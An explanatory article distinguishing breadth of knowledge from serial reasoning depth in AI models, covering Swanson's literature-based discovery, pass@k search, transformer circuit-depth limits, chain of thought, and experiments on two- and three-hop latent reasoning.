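# Combining Distant Knowledge and Reasoning in Long Chains: Two Separate Capabilities of AI Models

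## The two abilities and how to tell them apart

An AI model can solve a hard problem by combining knowledge from fields that rarely meet or by working through a long series of dependent steps. Breadth is the ability to combine facts, skills or methods that a model learned separately and that seldom appear together. Serial depth, or depth, is the number of reasoning steps in a task that must be done one after another because each needs the result of the last. A model's ability is how much depth it can handle without going wrong. A solution looks much the same whichever ability produced it, and a system with little of either can sometimes solve the problem by making a great many attempts.

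A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which performs calculations on the numbers the previous layer produced. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. It produces one token, which is added to the text before the next pass. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write a long chain of thought, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts during training. A verifier is a program, another model or a person that checks a candidate answer. In mathematics, the verifier may be Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

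### Breadth: fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The clearest example of breadth predates language models. In 1986 Don Swanson of the University of Chicago proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold triggers spasms that stop blood flow to the fingers. One set of medical papers showed that a fatty acid in fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another reported abnormally viscous blood in Raynaud's patients. Nobody had connected these findings in print. Swanson had no medical degree. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes him as a mathematician and information scientist.

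Swanson made the connection by working backwards from the disease. According to *EpiphaNet*, he searched for papers on Raynaud's and found a few reports of thick blood and stiff red cells, which suggested looking at research on blood in general. He then went through that research for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.

*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes the pattern in general terms. One literature establishes that A influences B and another that B influences C, but neither cites the other, so a possible link from A to C goes unnoticed even though both findings are published. By then, Swanson and Smalheiser had seven examples. One connected magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven separate intermediate links, and more than a dozen research groups later reported either low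 magnesium in migraine patients or some benefit from supplements.

The reasoning in the fish oil case is so short that anyone who had read both sets of papers could have done it in a minute. The hard part was having both in mind at once. Scientists cope with the growth of knowledge by splitting into specialties, but the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of specialties. A thousand specialties make 499,500 pairs, and ten thousand make almost fifty million.

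Listing the candidate links is easier than choosing among them. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ran an automated search outward from Raynaud's and ranked the results by the number of shared intermediate terms, fish oil came 1,025th. A more elaborate statistical ranking put it 1,512th. A person or a program still has to recognize which of the thousand-odd candidates deserves attention, and Swanson and Smalheiser said this takes a high level of subject expertise.

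A link of this kind is also not proof, because A can affect B and B can affect C while the effect of A on C is too small to matter. Swanson's conjecture needed a clinical trial, which Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks of fish oil, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from about 31 minutes to about 47. The benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without an underlying illness. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) took the trial as support for the main point, that separate literatures can hold new knowledge between them. That seems fair, though the trial supports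 this one conjecture more strongly than it supports the general method.

Breadth therefore requires combining facts as well as knowing many of them. A model trained on both literatures has learned both facts but may still never combine them.

### Serial depth: a calculation in which every line needs the last

Suppose we start with 7 and repeatedly square the number, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. We get 50, 77, 72, and then 34. This requires only school arithmetic, so knowledge of other subjects wouldn't help. But each number depends on the one before it, so with this method a hundred people would finish no sooner than one. Errors also carry forward, so if we write 76 instead of 77, the next number is 20 instead of 72, and the step after that starts from the wrong number.

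A task's depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, which can be much smaller than the total number of steps. Adding up a thousand numbers takes 999 additions, and one person keeping a running total has to do them in sequence. Five hundred people could instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and repeat until one total is left. That takes ten rounds, so the task has a depth of only ten.

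Depth also depends on the method. The sequence that starts with 7 reaches 72 at its fourth number and again at its thirteenth, so the same nine numbers keep repeating. A solver who notices this can quickly work out that the thousandth number is 69, while one who doesn't will compute all 999 rounds. A long chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a problem was deep, because the model may have missed a shortcut.

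The two properties can vary separately, at least as properties of tasks:

| | Narrow: one field is enough | Wide: needs fields that seldom meet |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow: few dependent steps** | Convert 40 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit | Connect fish oil to Raynaud's disease through blood viscosity |
| **Deep: many dependent steps** | Find the thousandth number in a sequence like the one above, with a divisor so large that nothing repeats | Prove Fermat's Last Theorem by linking elliptic curves to modular forms |

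Fermat's Last Theorem states that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to another cube, and that the same holds for every higher power. It belongs in the last cell of the table because its known proof joins two large bodies of theory and requires a great deal of work within each. Swanson and Smalheiser allowed for such cases when they remarked that any chain of scientific reasoning might lead to a discovery if its links lie in separate literatures. Their own examples mostly had one intermediate link at a time, but a chain can have more, and one with twenty links requires both breadth and depth. The table can't show whether the two abilities are also separate in actual models, which has to be tested by experiment.

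### Search volume: a third quantity that can imitate either

Search volume is the number of separate attempts or candidate ideas that a system tries on one problem. It is mostly a matter of budget. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers call this quantity pass@k. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving some problem on each attempt. The chance of at least one success is just under 10% in a hundred attempts, about 63% in a thousand (1 − 0.999^1000), and about 95% in three thousand, even though the model itself doesn't improve.

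That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that a verifier can recognise a correct answer. If the model has the same blind spot every time, the thousandth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. Without a verifier, a user who picks one of the thousand answers at random still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Even a decent verifier may not be enough. If it wrongly passes 1% of bad answers, it will approve about ten of them for every right one, and the user will still have to work out which of the eleven is correct.

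With a good verifier, though, search can substitute for breadth. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern sketches a program that draws two stored facts at random and asks a model for a non-obvious connection between them. A second model, the critic, scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness, and the program adds good results to the store, where they can be paired with other facts. The design relies on judging ideas being easier than inventing them. It is also wasteful because almost all combinations are useless, and Gwern's rough upper bound is twenty times the ordinary cost of running the model. Such a system could find the link between fish oil and Raynaud's without being especially good at seeing connections, provided that the critic was good enough to recognize it.

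Depth can be imitated in the same way. If each step in a 100-step chain has a 93.3% chance of being right, the whole chain is right about once in a thousand tries. A thousand tries are therefore more likely than not to produce at least one flawless chain, which checking the results can then identify.

A related selection effect arises when someone runs a model once on each of many problems and reports the wins. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Terence Tao*, 2026) that, in systematic studies, AI tools solved perhaps 1% or 2% of the open problems they attempted. At that rate, trying 600 problems would yield about six to twelve solutions, and the public hears about those. The figure predates the larger results of 2026 and is a poor guide to models at the end of that year, but the selection effect does not depend on the exact rate. Tao also told the podcast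 that AI excels at breadth and human experts at depth. By breadth he meant covering very many problems of moderate difficulty, so his distinction is different from the one in this section.

### Patel's puzzle

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel did much to popularise the question of which ability models have and which they lack. In the August 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he asked Amodei why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. He said that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure.

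Amodei admitted that he did not really have an answer. He guessed that making connections takes a fairly high level of skill as well as knowledge, and that the models were just short of that level. He also contrasted biology, where discovery depends on knowing a lot of things, with physics, where one has to think and come up with a formula. This contrast is close to the one between breadth and depth.

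Other explanations followed. The economist Tyler Cowen had joked in 2023 that models had probably made such connections and nobody had asked for them. In *Dwarkesh's Question*, posted on Marginal Revolution in February 2025, he was less sure, and relayed Patel's report that no good answers had come in. Gwern answered that models do no background search. They respond to a prompt and stop, whereas people keep thinking about things in idle moments. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, suggested in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson* in June 2026 that the trouble might come from producing text one likely token at a time. A valuable link to a distant field is an unlikely continuation. Patel thought the training data mattered more, and that problems requiring such links would teach models to find them.

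These explanations imply different remedies. If Cowen was right, better questions would have been enough. If Gwern was right, the models needed more search, if Patel was right, they needed different training, and if Amodei was right, they simply had to improve. Nobody ran an experiment to distinguish between these explanations, and in the meantime the models improved in several of these ways at once.

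The results of 2026 have shifted the question from why AI models make no discoveries to how a given discovery came about. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, OpenAI announced on 20 May that an internal model had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The next month, Patel told Sanderson that this looked like what he himself had asked for, and that he was moving the goalposts by asking for something harder. In August, the AI evaluation group METR stated in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that language models had shown they could make novel discoveries across many domains. It found that discovery had accelerated sharply for software vulnerabilities and more mildly in mathematics.

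### What would count as evidence

Sanderson described three ways an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, then still open: a "lightning bolt" between two fields the model already knows, a whole new theory, or raw hustle, meaning a very long chain of reasoning with no new ideas. The lightning bolt relies on breadth of knowledge, while hustle relies on depth of reasoning. Theory-building isn't obviously either of these or a mixture of the two, and a success shouldn't be attributed to breadth or depth just because those are the available categories. Search could also explain a success by any of the three routes. Li and Litt (2026), in *Daniel Litt*, credit current models with much the same strengths: grinding through calculations, combining known techniques and searching enormous spaces.

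The best sign of breadth is that an expert who is told the connecting idea in a sentence can finish the proof without much trouble, which means that finding the connection was the hard part. Sanderson made this point about one of the year's proofs, whose central idea he thought a specialist would know how to develop. However, if an old paper had already connected the ideas, the model may have found or remembered the answer, which is useful but is a different achievement.

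The hint barely helps with a deep solution, because most of the steps remain and each is routine to someone in the field. One experiment to test for depth is to lengthen the chain while keeping the required knowledge fixed, and see whether the success rate falls. Another is to limit the length of the chain of thought and use the saved compute for extra attempts. If one long attempt succeeds where many short ones with the same total compute fail, the solution depended on depth.

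To tell whether a result came from search, readers need a record of the failures as well as the successes. It should include how many attempts the system made, on how many problems, and how the successful attempt was selected. A success rate that is tiny for one attempt but rises with more attempts, as measured by pass@k, suggests that the result depended on search volume. So does a result that disappears when the verifier is removed. AI companies have little reason to publish such records, and Tao complained that they tend to disclose only their successes.

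None of these tests cleanly separates the two abilities, because a model can search through many ideas within a single chain of thought. A hundred pages of reasoning might be one long argument, or fifty two-page ideas, of which the model dropped forty-nine. Counting tokens can't distinguish these cases. Tracing which lines the final answer depends on works better, although some of the reasoning may have happened inside the forward passes and left no lines to trace.

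## Why one forward pass is shallow and written steps make it deeper

The forward pass that produces the next token has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many results it can build on one another, however hard the question is. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem needs, makes this limit precise by treating the model as a circuit.

### Circuits and their depth

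A circuit consists of gates joined by wires. Each gate takes bits (zeros and ones) as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its input. Wires carry results forward to later gates and never loop back. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

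Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time. As Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out, with one processor per gate the running time depends only on the depth. Checking that eight bits are all 1 takes seven two-input AND gates but a depth of only three, because the gates can combine the bits in pairs, like the people adding a thousand numbers in the previous section. More gates on the same level let a circuit do more at once, but a gate can use only results from earlier levels. In a circuit five levels deep, no result can rest on more than five steps in a row. (This width is a matter of hardware and is not the same thing as breadth.)

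A circuit can skip the steps by storing the answer to every possible input, but for 100 input bits it would need about 10^30 entries. Theorists therefore study what shallow circuits can compute at polynomial size, where the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its cube.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of polynomial size and constant depth, using gates with any number of inputs. Constant depth means that the number of levels doesn't grow with the length of the input. Besides AND, OR and NOT, these circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. With these gates, the circuits can add a long list of numbers or multiply two long numbers, although people do both in many steps.

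### What fits into one pass

Nearly all language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, every position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions, usually only earlier ones, and then does a small calculation of its own. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that in one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by circuits of constant depth. Roughly, this is because the sums, products and divisions inside a layer fit into a constant-depth circuit, and stacking a fixed number of such circuits gives another one.

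The proof assumes that the number of bits in each number inside the model is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Such a number can identify any position in the text but can't store the whole text. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond anything practical, so more precise arithmetic is unlikely to overcome it.

Transformers are fast to train on huge amounts of text because they do so much of their work in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that this parallelism also causes the limit, and they speculated that any equally parallel design would be similarly shallow.

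The depth limit of a single forward pass matters for long chains of reasoning. It doesn't explain why a model might miss Swanson's two-step link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, since modern models have dozens of layers.

### Four shuffles of five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a coin under the first, and someone shuffles them four times. The table shows where each shuffle sends the cup at each position.

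| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First shuffle** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| **Second shuffle** | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Third shuffle** | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **Fourth shuffle** | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The obvious method is to follow the coin from 1 to 2, then to 5, to 3, and back to 5. That takes four lookups, and each one after the first depends on the previous result.

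A single forward pass can't write down where the coin is, but it can merge the shuffles in pairs. Merging the first two gives a shuffle that sends positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. At the same time, merging the last two gives one that sends them to 1, 4, 2, 3, 5. Merging these two results gives 5, 3, 2, 4, 1, so a coin that starts at position 1 ends at position 5. This takes two rounds instead of four, but fifteen lookups instead of four, because each of the three merges has to cover all five positions where the coin might be.

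With 1,024 shuffles, the shortcut takes ten rounds. Each round uses some layers, so a model with a fixed number of layers runs out when the list is long enough. Probably no other shortcut avoids this limit. In 1986 David Barrington proved that composing permutations (rearrangements) of five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that can be solved by polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as most theorists believe, no fixed number of layers can handle shuffle lists of every length.

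When the model can write out its steps, it first writes "2". The next pass reads that token, looks up position 2 in the second shuffle and writes "5". Each pass does one lookup, so a few layers are enough for a list of any length.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this kind of task. Even models with few layers did well with written steps, while accuracy without them mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers. Written steps also give a model more to learn from during training, so the researchers added a control in which models learned to predict the running results but could not read them back. These models did worse than those with written steps on all three tasks that are hard to do in parallel. The researchers tested the models with written steps by giving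 them the correct earlier steps and checking whether they predicted every next one, so the results don't show whether the models could recover from their own errors.

### How writing adds depth

Li and colleagues also proved a general theorem: a transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can do anything that a circuit with T gates can do, provided that T is polynomial in the input length. In their construction, the model evaluates one gate per token:

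1. The position of the token identifies the next gate, its type and the two earlier results it needs.
2. Attention, the part of a layer that gathers information from other positions, fetches those two results.
3. The rest of the layer computes the gate's output, and the model writes it as the next token.

When a model writes down a result, the next forward pass can take it in at the first layer and use every layer to work on it. A model's opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to measure, is the length of the longest calculation it can do without going through such readable steps.

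The theorem counts gates, not levels, so the construction spends a token even on gates that could have worked in parallel. It also allows a different set of weights for each input length, which real models don't have. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, avoided this by using one set of weights for all lengths, at the price of a slightly modified transformer. They found that the number of written steps matters a great deal:

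- If it grows with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little or nothing.
- If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can track the cups, or simulate any other machine with a fixed number of states.
- If it can grow as any polynomial, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

Li and colleagues explain why very short chains add so little. A wide circuit can try every possible chain in parallel and keep the one whose steps are consistent. For ten tokens that are each 0 or 1, there are 1,024 chains, which is manageable. For a hundred, there are about 10^30. A wider search can therefore replace depth in principle, but the number of chains to try doubles with every binary step.

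### A few more layers go a long way

The limit on a single pass concerns inputs that grow without end, and the inputs people give to models don't. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how much a given number of layers can handle. For problems like the cups, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for a list of n items, where the brackets mean rounding up. By that formula, 32 layers can handle 64 shuffles and 80 layers can handle 262,144. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

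They also considered whether a path connects two points in a network, a simple model of following a chain of inferences. 32 layers are enough to solve this for 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for about two billion. But the construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space for a network of n points. This comes to two million tokens for 128 points and about 10^28 for two billion, so the 80-layer figure has no practical meaning.

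These results show only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of permutations and recorded the longest sequence each could track with 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about five more layers, close to the theoretical figure of four. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven permutations. On the fitted lines, a 24-layer model of ordinary width can track about 300 permutations, and a six-layer model would need a width in the hundreds of trillions to match it. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the widths they tested, but it shows how poorly width replaces depth on this task.

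For the cups, layers add depth more efficiently than tokens, since ten rounds of merging replace about a thousand written steps. This works only because two shuffles merge into something no bigger than a single shuffle. The squaring sequence from the previous section can also be merged this way, because with a divisor of 101, a table of 101 entries describes any number of squarings. If the divisor has 300 digits, the table becomes impossibly large, and no similar shortcut is known.

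### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that problems without such a shortcut are common in practice. It calls a problem parallel if polynomial-size circuits can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the input length, and inherently serial otherwise. By this definition the cups problem is parallel, even though a fixed number of layers probably can't solve it for every input length.

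One hypothesis is that progress on many important tasks requires more computation in sequence, not just more in parallel. The proposed examples are predicting how grids of cells change under local rules, simulating many interacting bodies, making a series of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

The argument is strongest for the grids. One of them, Rule 110, has only eight rules, yet it can carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for predicting it would be a shortcut for every problem in P. The argument is weaker for mathematical questions. Liu and colleagues observe that a school word problem resembles a small arithmetic circuit, and that evaluating arithmetic circuits in general is as hard as any problem in P. But that result covers circuits of every size, so it doesn't show that a five-step problem is deep.

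Liu and colleagues admit that even when a general problem has no parallel solution, most instances that arise in practice may have one, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. They also say that the hypothesis applies less well to problems outside P, where the amount of computation matters more than its order. Searching for a proof of limited length may well fall outside P, since each candidate is quick to check but the number of candidates is enormous. The hypothesis therefore gives little reason to expect that depth alone would solve open problems in mathematics.

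Running a model repeatedly doesn't always add depth. Diffusion models start from noise and refine a whole answer over many rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that if a single round stays within TC⁰ and the answer has a fixed size, a well-trained diffusion model also stays within TC⁰, however many rounds it runs. The rounds all approach the same answer, which a shallow circuit can approximate.

### What the theorems leave open

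The impossibility results are about the worst case. If a model can't solve a problem in this sense, it gives a wrong answer on some long enough input, but it may still be right on nearly every input that anyone tries. These limits on a single pass hold however the model was trained. The positive results show only that there are weights that would solve the problem, and training may never find them.

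Most of the limits also rest on unproved conjectures. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves one that does not. The task is to follow a chain of pointers, where the entry found in one table determines where to look in the next. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order. Each position in the text can draw only on earlier positions, so when the model processes the last table in the chain, it cannot tell which entry will matter. The paper proves that a model with L layers needs a size that grows as a power of the prompt length to follow L pointers. Adding one more layer removes this requirement, and so does writing out the steps, even for a model with a single layer.

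The theorem gives certainty, but only for extremely long prompts. For a model with 28 layers, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that the minimum prompt length is a number with more than 10^34 digits.

The other limits depend on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹ (for the cups) or on P containing problems with no fast parallel solution (for the Serial Scaling Hypothesis). Both conjectures appear to be still open in early December 2026, even though AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory that year. In November they proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026), but that result concerns the size of circuits that add and multiply numbers and does not separate TC⁰ from NC¹. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve, was still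 open on 3 December (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, had judged that the proofs OpenAI released in October brought it no closer to being settled, but by late November Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, felt that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

Proving the two conjectures would make the theorems unconditional. Expert confidence in the conjectures doesn't rule out a disproof. Aaronson recalled colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices, was 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, some fixed number of layers might be able to track the cups through a list of any length. The result of Chen and colleagues and the measurements on trained models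 would still stand.

### A test on three open models

In August 2026 Kurtulush reported testing whether ordinary benchmarks show the same pattern. The test used five benchmarks and three open models from 2024, Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The models had to answer directly in one condition, usually within 32 tokens, and could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning in the other.

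Written steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. The gain was between 0 and 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice tests mostly of knowledge. On the programming test HumanEval, the largest model gained 23 points and Llama gained 9, but the smallest lost 29, a drop the researchers could not explain. Across the fifteen model-benchmark pairs, the rank correlation between assigned depth and the gain from written steps was 0.661.

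That correlation is less precise than it looks. Depth was coded as 4 for mathematics and programming and 1 for the multiple-choice tests. With only these two values, even a perfect separation of the two groups would have given a correlation of 0.85, and the reported figure is lower entirely because of the smallest model's loss on HumanEval. The original classification placed programming between the other two categories, and coding it that way would have given a correlation of 0.83. The fifteen points also aren't independent, because they come from three models and five benchmarks.

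The results within a single benchmark are better evidence, because they compare problems of the same kind. For the 32-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they were:

| Calculation steps in the problem | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct when answering directly** | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| **Correct with written steps** | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
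| **Number of problems** | 48 | 444 | 294 | 14 |

When the model answers directly, its accuracy falls sharply as the chain gets longer, but with written steps it barely falls. The last column covers only fourteen problems, so its 7.1% is a single problem, but the drop between three steps and four is based on hundreds. Memorization doesn't explain the pattern, because the gain from written steps stayed between 60 and 65 points when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems.

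The comparison with the knowledge tests is weaker because the models already scored 82% to 95% on ARC-Challenge without written steps, which left little room for improvement. These scores may be high partly because the models had seen the questions in training. An early draft reported that written steps lowered scores on both knowledge tests, but this was a scoring error. The program took the first answer letter it found, even when the model was only listing the options.

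Kurtulush also concedes that written steps give a model more computation as well as more depth, and that the experiment can't separate the two. An older test by Jason Wei and colleagues, which Li and colleagues discuss, comes closer to separating them. When a model wrote a row of dots as long as the reasoning it would have needed, it did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots gave it extra forward passes but no intermediate results to build on.

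## Joining facts that were learned separately

To answer "Where was the author of *Frankenstein* born?", a model has to recall that Mary Shelley wrote the book and then that she was born in London. Each step from one fact to the next is called a hop, so this is a two-hop question. Mary Shelley, whom the question never names, is the bridge between the two facts. Models often fail such questions when they have to answer immediately, although the theorems on depth give no reason to expect trouble with two dependent lookups. Recent experiments trace many of these failures to where and how a model stores its facts.

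### Two lookups in one pass

A model that answers immediately has to fit both lookups into its layers:

1. The early layers process "the author of *Frankenstein*" and retrieve Mary Shelley at the last word of that phrase.
2. Attention carries this result to the end of the question, along with the information that the question asks for a birthplace.
3. The remaining layers look up where Mary Shelley was born.

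The order matters because results move only upwards through the layers, and models seem to store each fact mostly in a few neighbouring ones. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example of a first fact in layer 20 and a second in layer 10. The model finds the bridge only after passing the layer where it could have used it. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024) found that models often retrieve the bridge but that the later layers don't use it. A model that writes down "Mary Shelley" avoids the problem, because the next pass starts again from the first layer.

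### The compositionality gap

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. They measured what they called the compositionality gap, which *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines as the share of cases where a model answers both single-hop questions correctly but gets the combined question wrong. Wang, Yue and colleagues report in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) that the gap was considerable and did not shrink as the models grew.

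The failure to join separately learned facts is still easy to find in small models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with one to two billion parameters on 20 two-step chains. Each model correctly answered at least 19 of the 20 questions for each step on its own, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their first phrasing. The models typically erred by giving the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

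A correct answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have guessed it without combining the facts. For example, a model could be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name and "United States" appear together many times in its training data, so "United States" is a good guess even without knowing the year. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*

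Researchers can also avoid this problem by looking inside the model. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) ran 45,595 two-hop prompts through three sizes of LLaMA-2 in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* To test the first hop, they changed a prompt about "the singer of 'Thriller'" to one about "the singer of 'Superstition'" and checked whether the internal signal for Stevie Wonder grew stronger. It did in about 70% of cases, against 50% by chance. To test the second hop, they artificially strengthened that signal and checked whether the model's answer about the singer's mother moved closer to its answer about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did in about 60% of cases, again against 50% by chance. Both effects occurred together about 40% of the time, against 25% by chance.

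Results for individual question types varied widely around these averages. For up to 23% of the types, evidence of two real hops appeared in more than 80% of prompts. Larger models were clearly better at the first hop but hardly better at the second, which fits the idea that the second lookup is the bottleneck.

### Small models trained from scratch

Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. One run used 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data contained all 40,000 facts and roughly 270,000 two-hop combinations, and the test used other combinations. After about 14,000 training steps, the model had memorized its training data, but its accuracy on the unseen combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. The researchers continued training for about fifty times as long, and this accuracy rose to almost 100%, a kind of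 late generalization known as grokking.

The exception was the 5% of facts that had appeared in training only on their own. The model could recall each of them but couldn't combine one with another, even after two million training steps.

Wang and colleagues explained this by tracing signals through the model's eight layers. The lower layers retrieve the bridge, and the layers above the fifth retrieve the second fact. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of any fact used for the second hop, and training pushes the model to store one only for facts that appear as second hops. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested cases where only one of the two facts had been part of a combination in training. The model succeeded when that was the second fact and failed when it was the first, which fits this account well.

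Wang and colleagues suggested letting layers share their stored facts. Zhang and colleagues did so by giving the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four, so the input effectively goes through the same four layers twice. This looped model could handle every kind of combination, including those where neither fact had been combined before.

Long training may matter less than it first seemed. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that models follow the same reasoning path before and after grokking on familiar kinds of data, and that a model can grok without forming a general circuit for two-hop reasoning.

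### Teaching new facts to a trained model

Balesni and colleagues studied this question in full-sized language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. They invented 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay; Hay was born in Showing" and taught the models the individual facts by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to show the models what to do. They tested the models on the other 243.

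The models recalled the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, all four scored no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues then forced Llama to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, but the model still failed. Storage order alone is unlikely to explain the failures, since facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time.

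Putting both facts in the same training document or in the prompt did help. So did inventing only the first fact and relying on the model's existing knowledge for the second. For example, the researchers taught Llama that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 such datasets, the model knew more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps. No document had mentioned the woman together with the answer, so this is good evidence of real two-hop reasoning, though 20% is well short of the 65% that perfect joining would have given.

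*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers an explanation for much of the shortfall. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The training changes what happens near the output, where the model produces the word "Japan". But the second hop, such as finding the country's head of state, reads the bridge in the middle layers, where the person's country still looks like the old one.

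To check this, Shi took the internal state that the original model has when it reads the name of the new country, and inserted it at the bridge. This raised the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 21–28% to about 55% on a fill-in-the-blank version of 213 test questions. With a training method that directly targets the same state, Qwen2.5 answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning and 54% for the original model on the facts it already had.

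So these models could still do the second hop, but the new fact was in a form that the second hop couldn't use. Shi's explanation applies to bridges the model already knows, such as Japan, but it doesn't establish why Balesni's models failed when the bridge was an invented person.

### The newest models can do more hops

Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models from 2025 on facts they had learned in ordinary training. A typical question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The facts are so unrelated that a model is unlikely to have seen them combined. Always giving the most common answer scores below 5%. The models had to answer immediately, but in some runs the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler.

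| | **Two hops** | **Two hops, with filler** | **Three hops** | **Three hops, with filler** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4** | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

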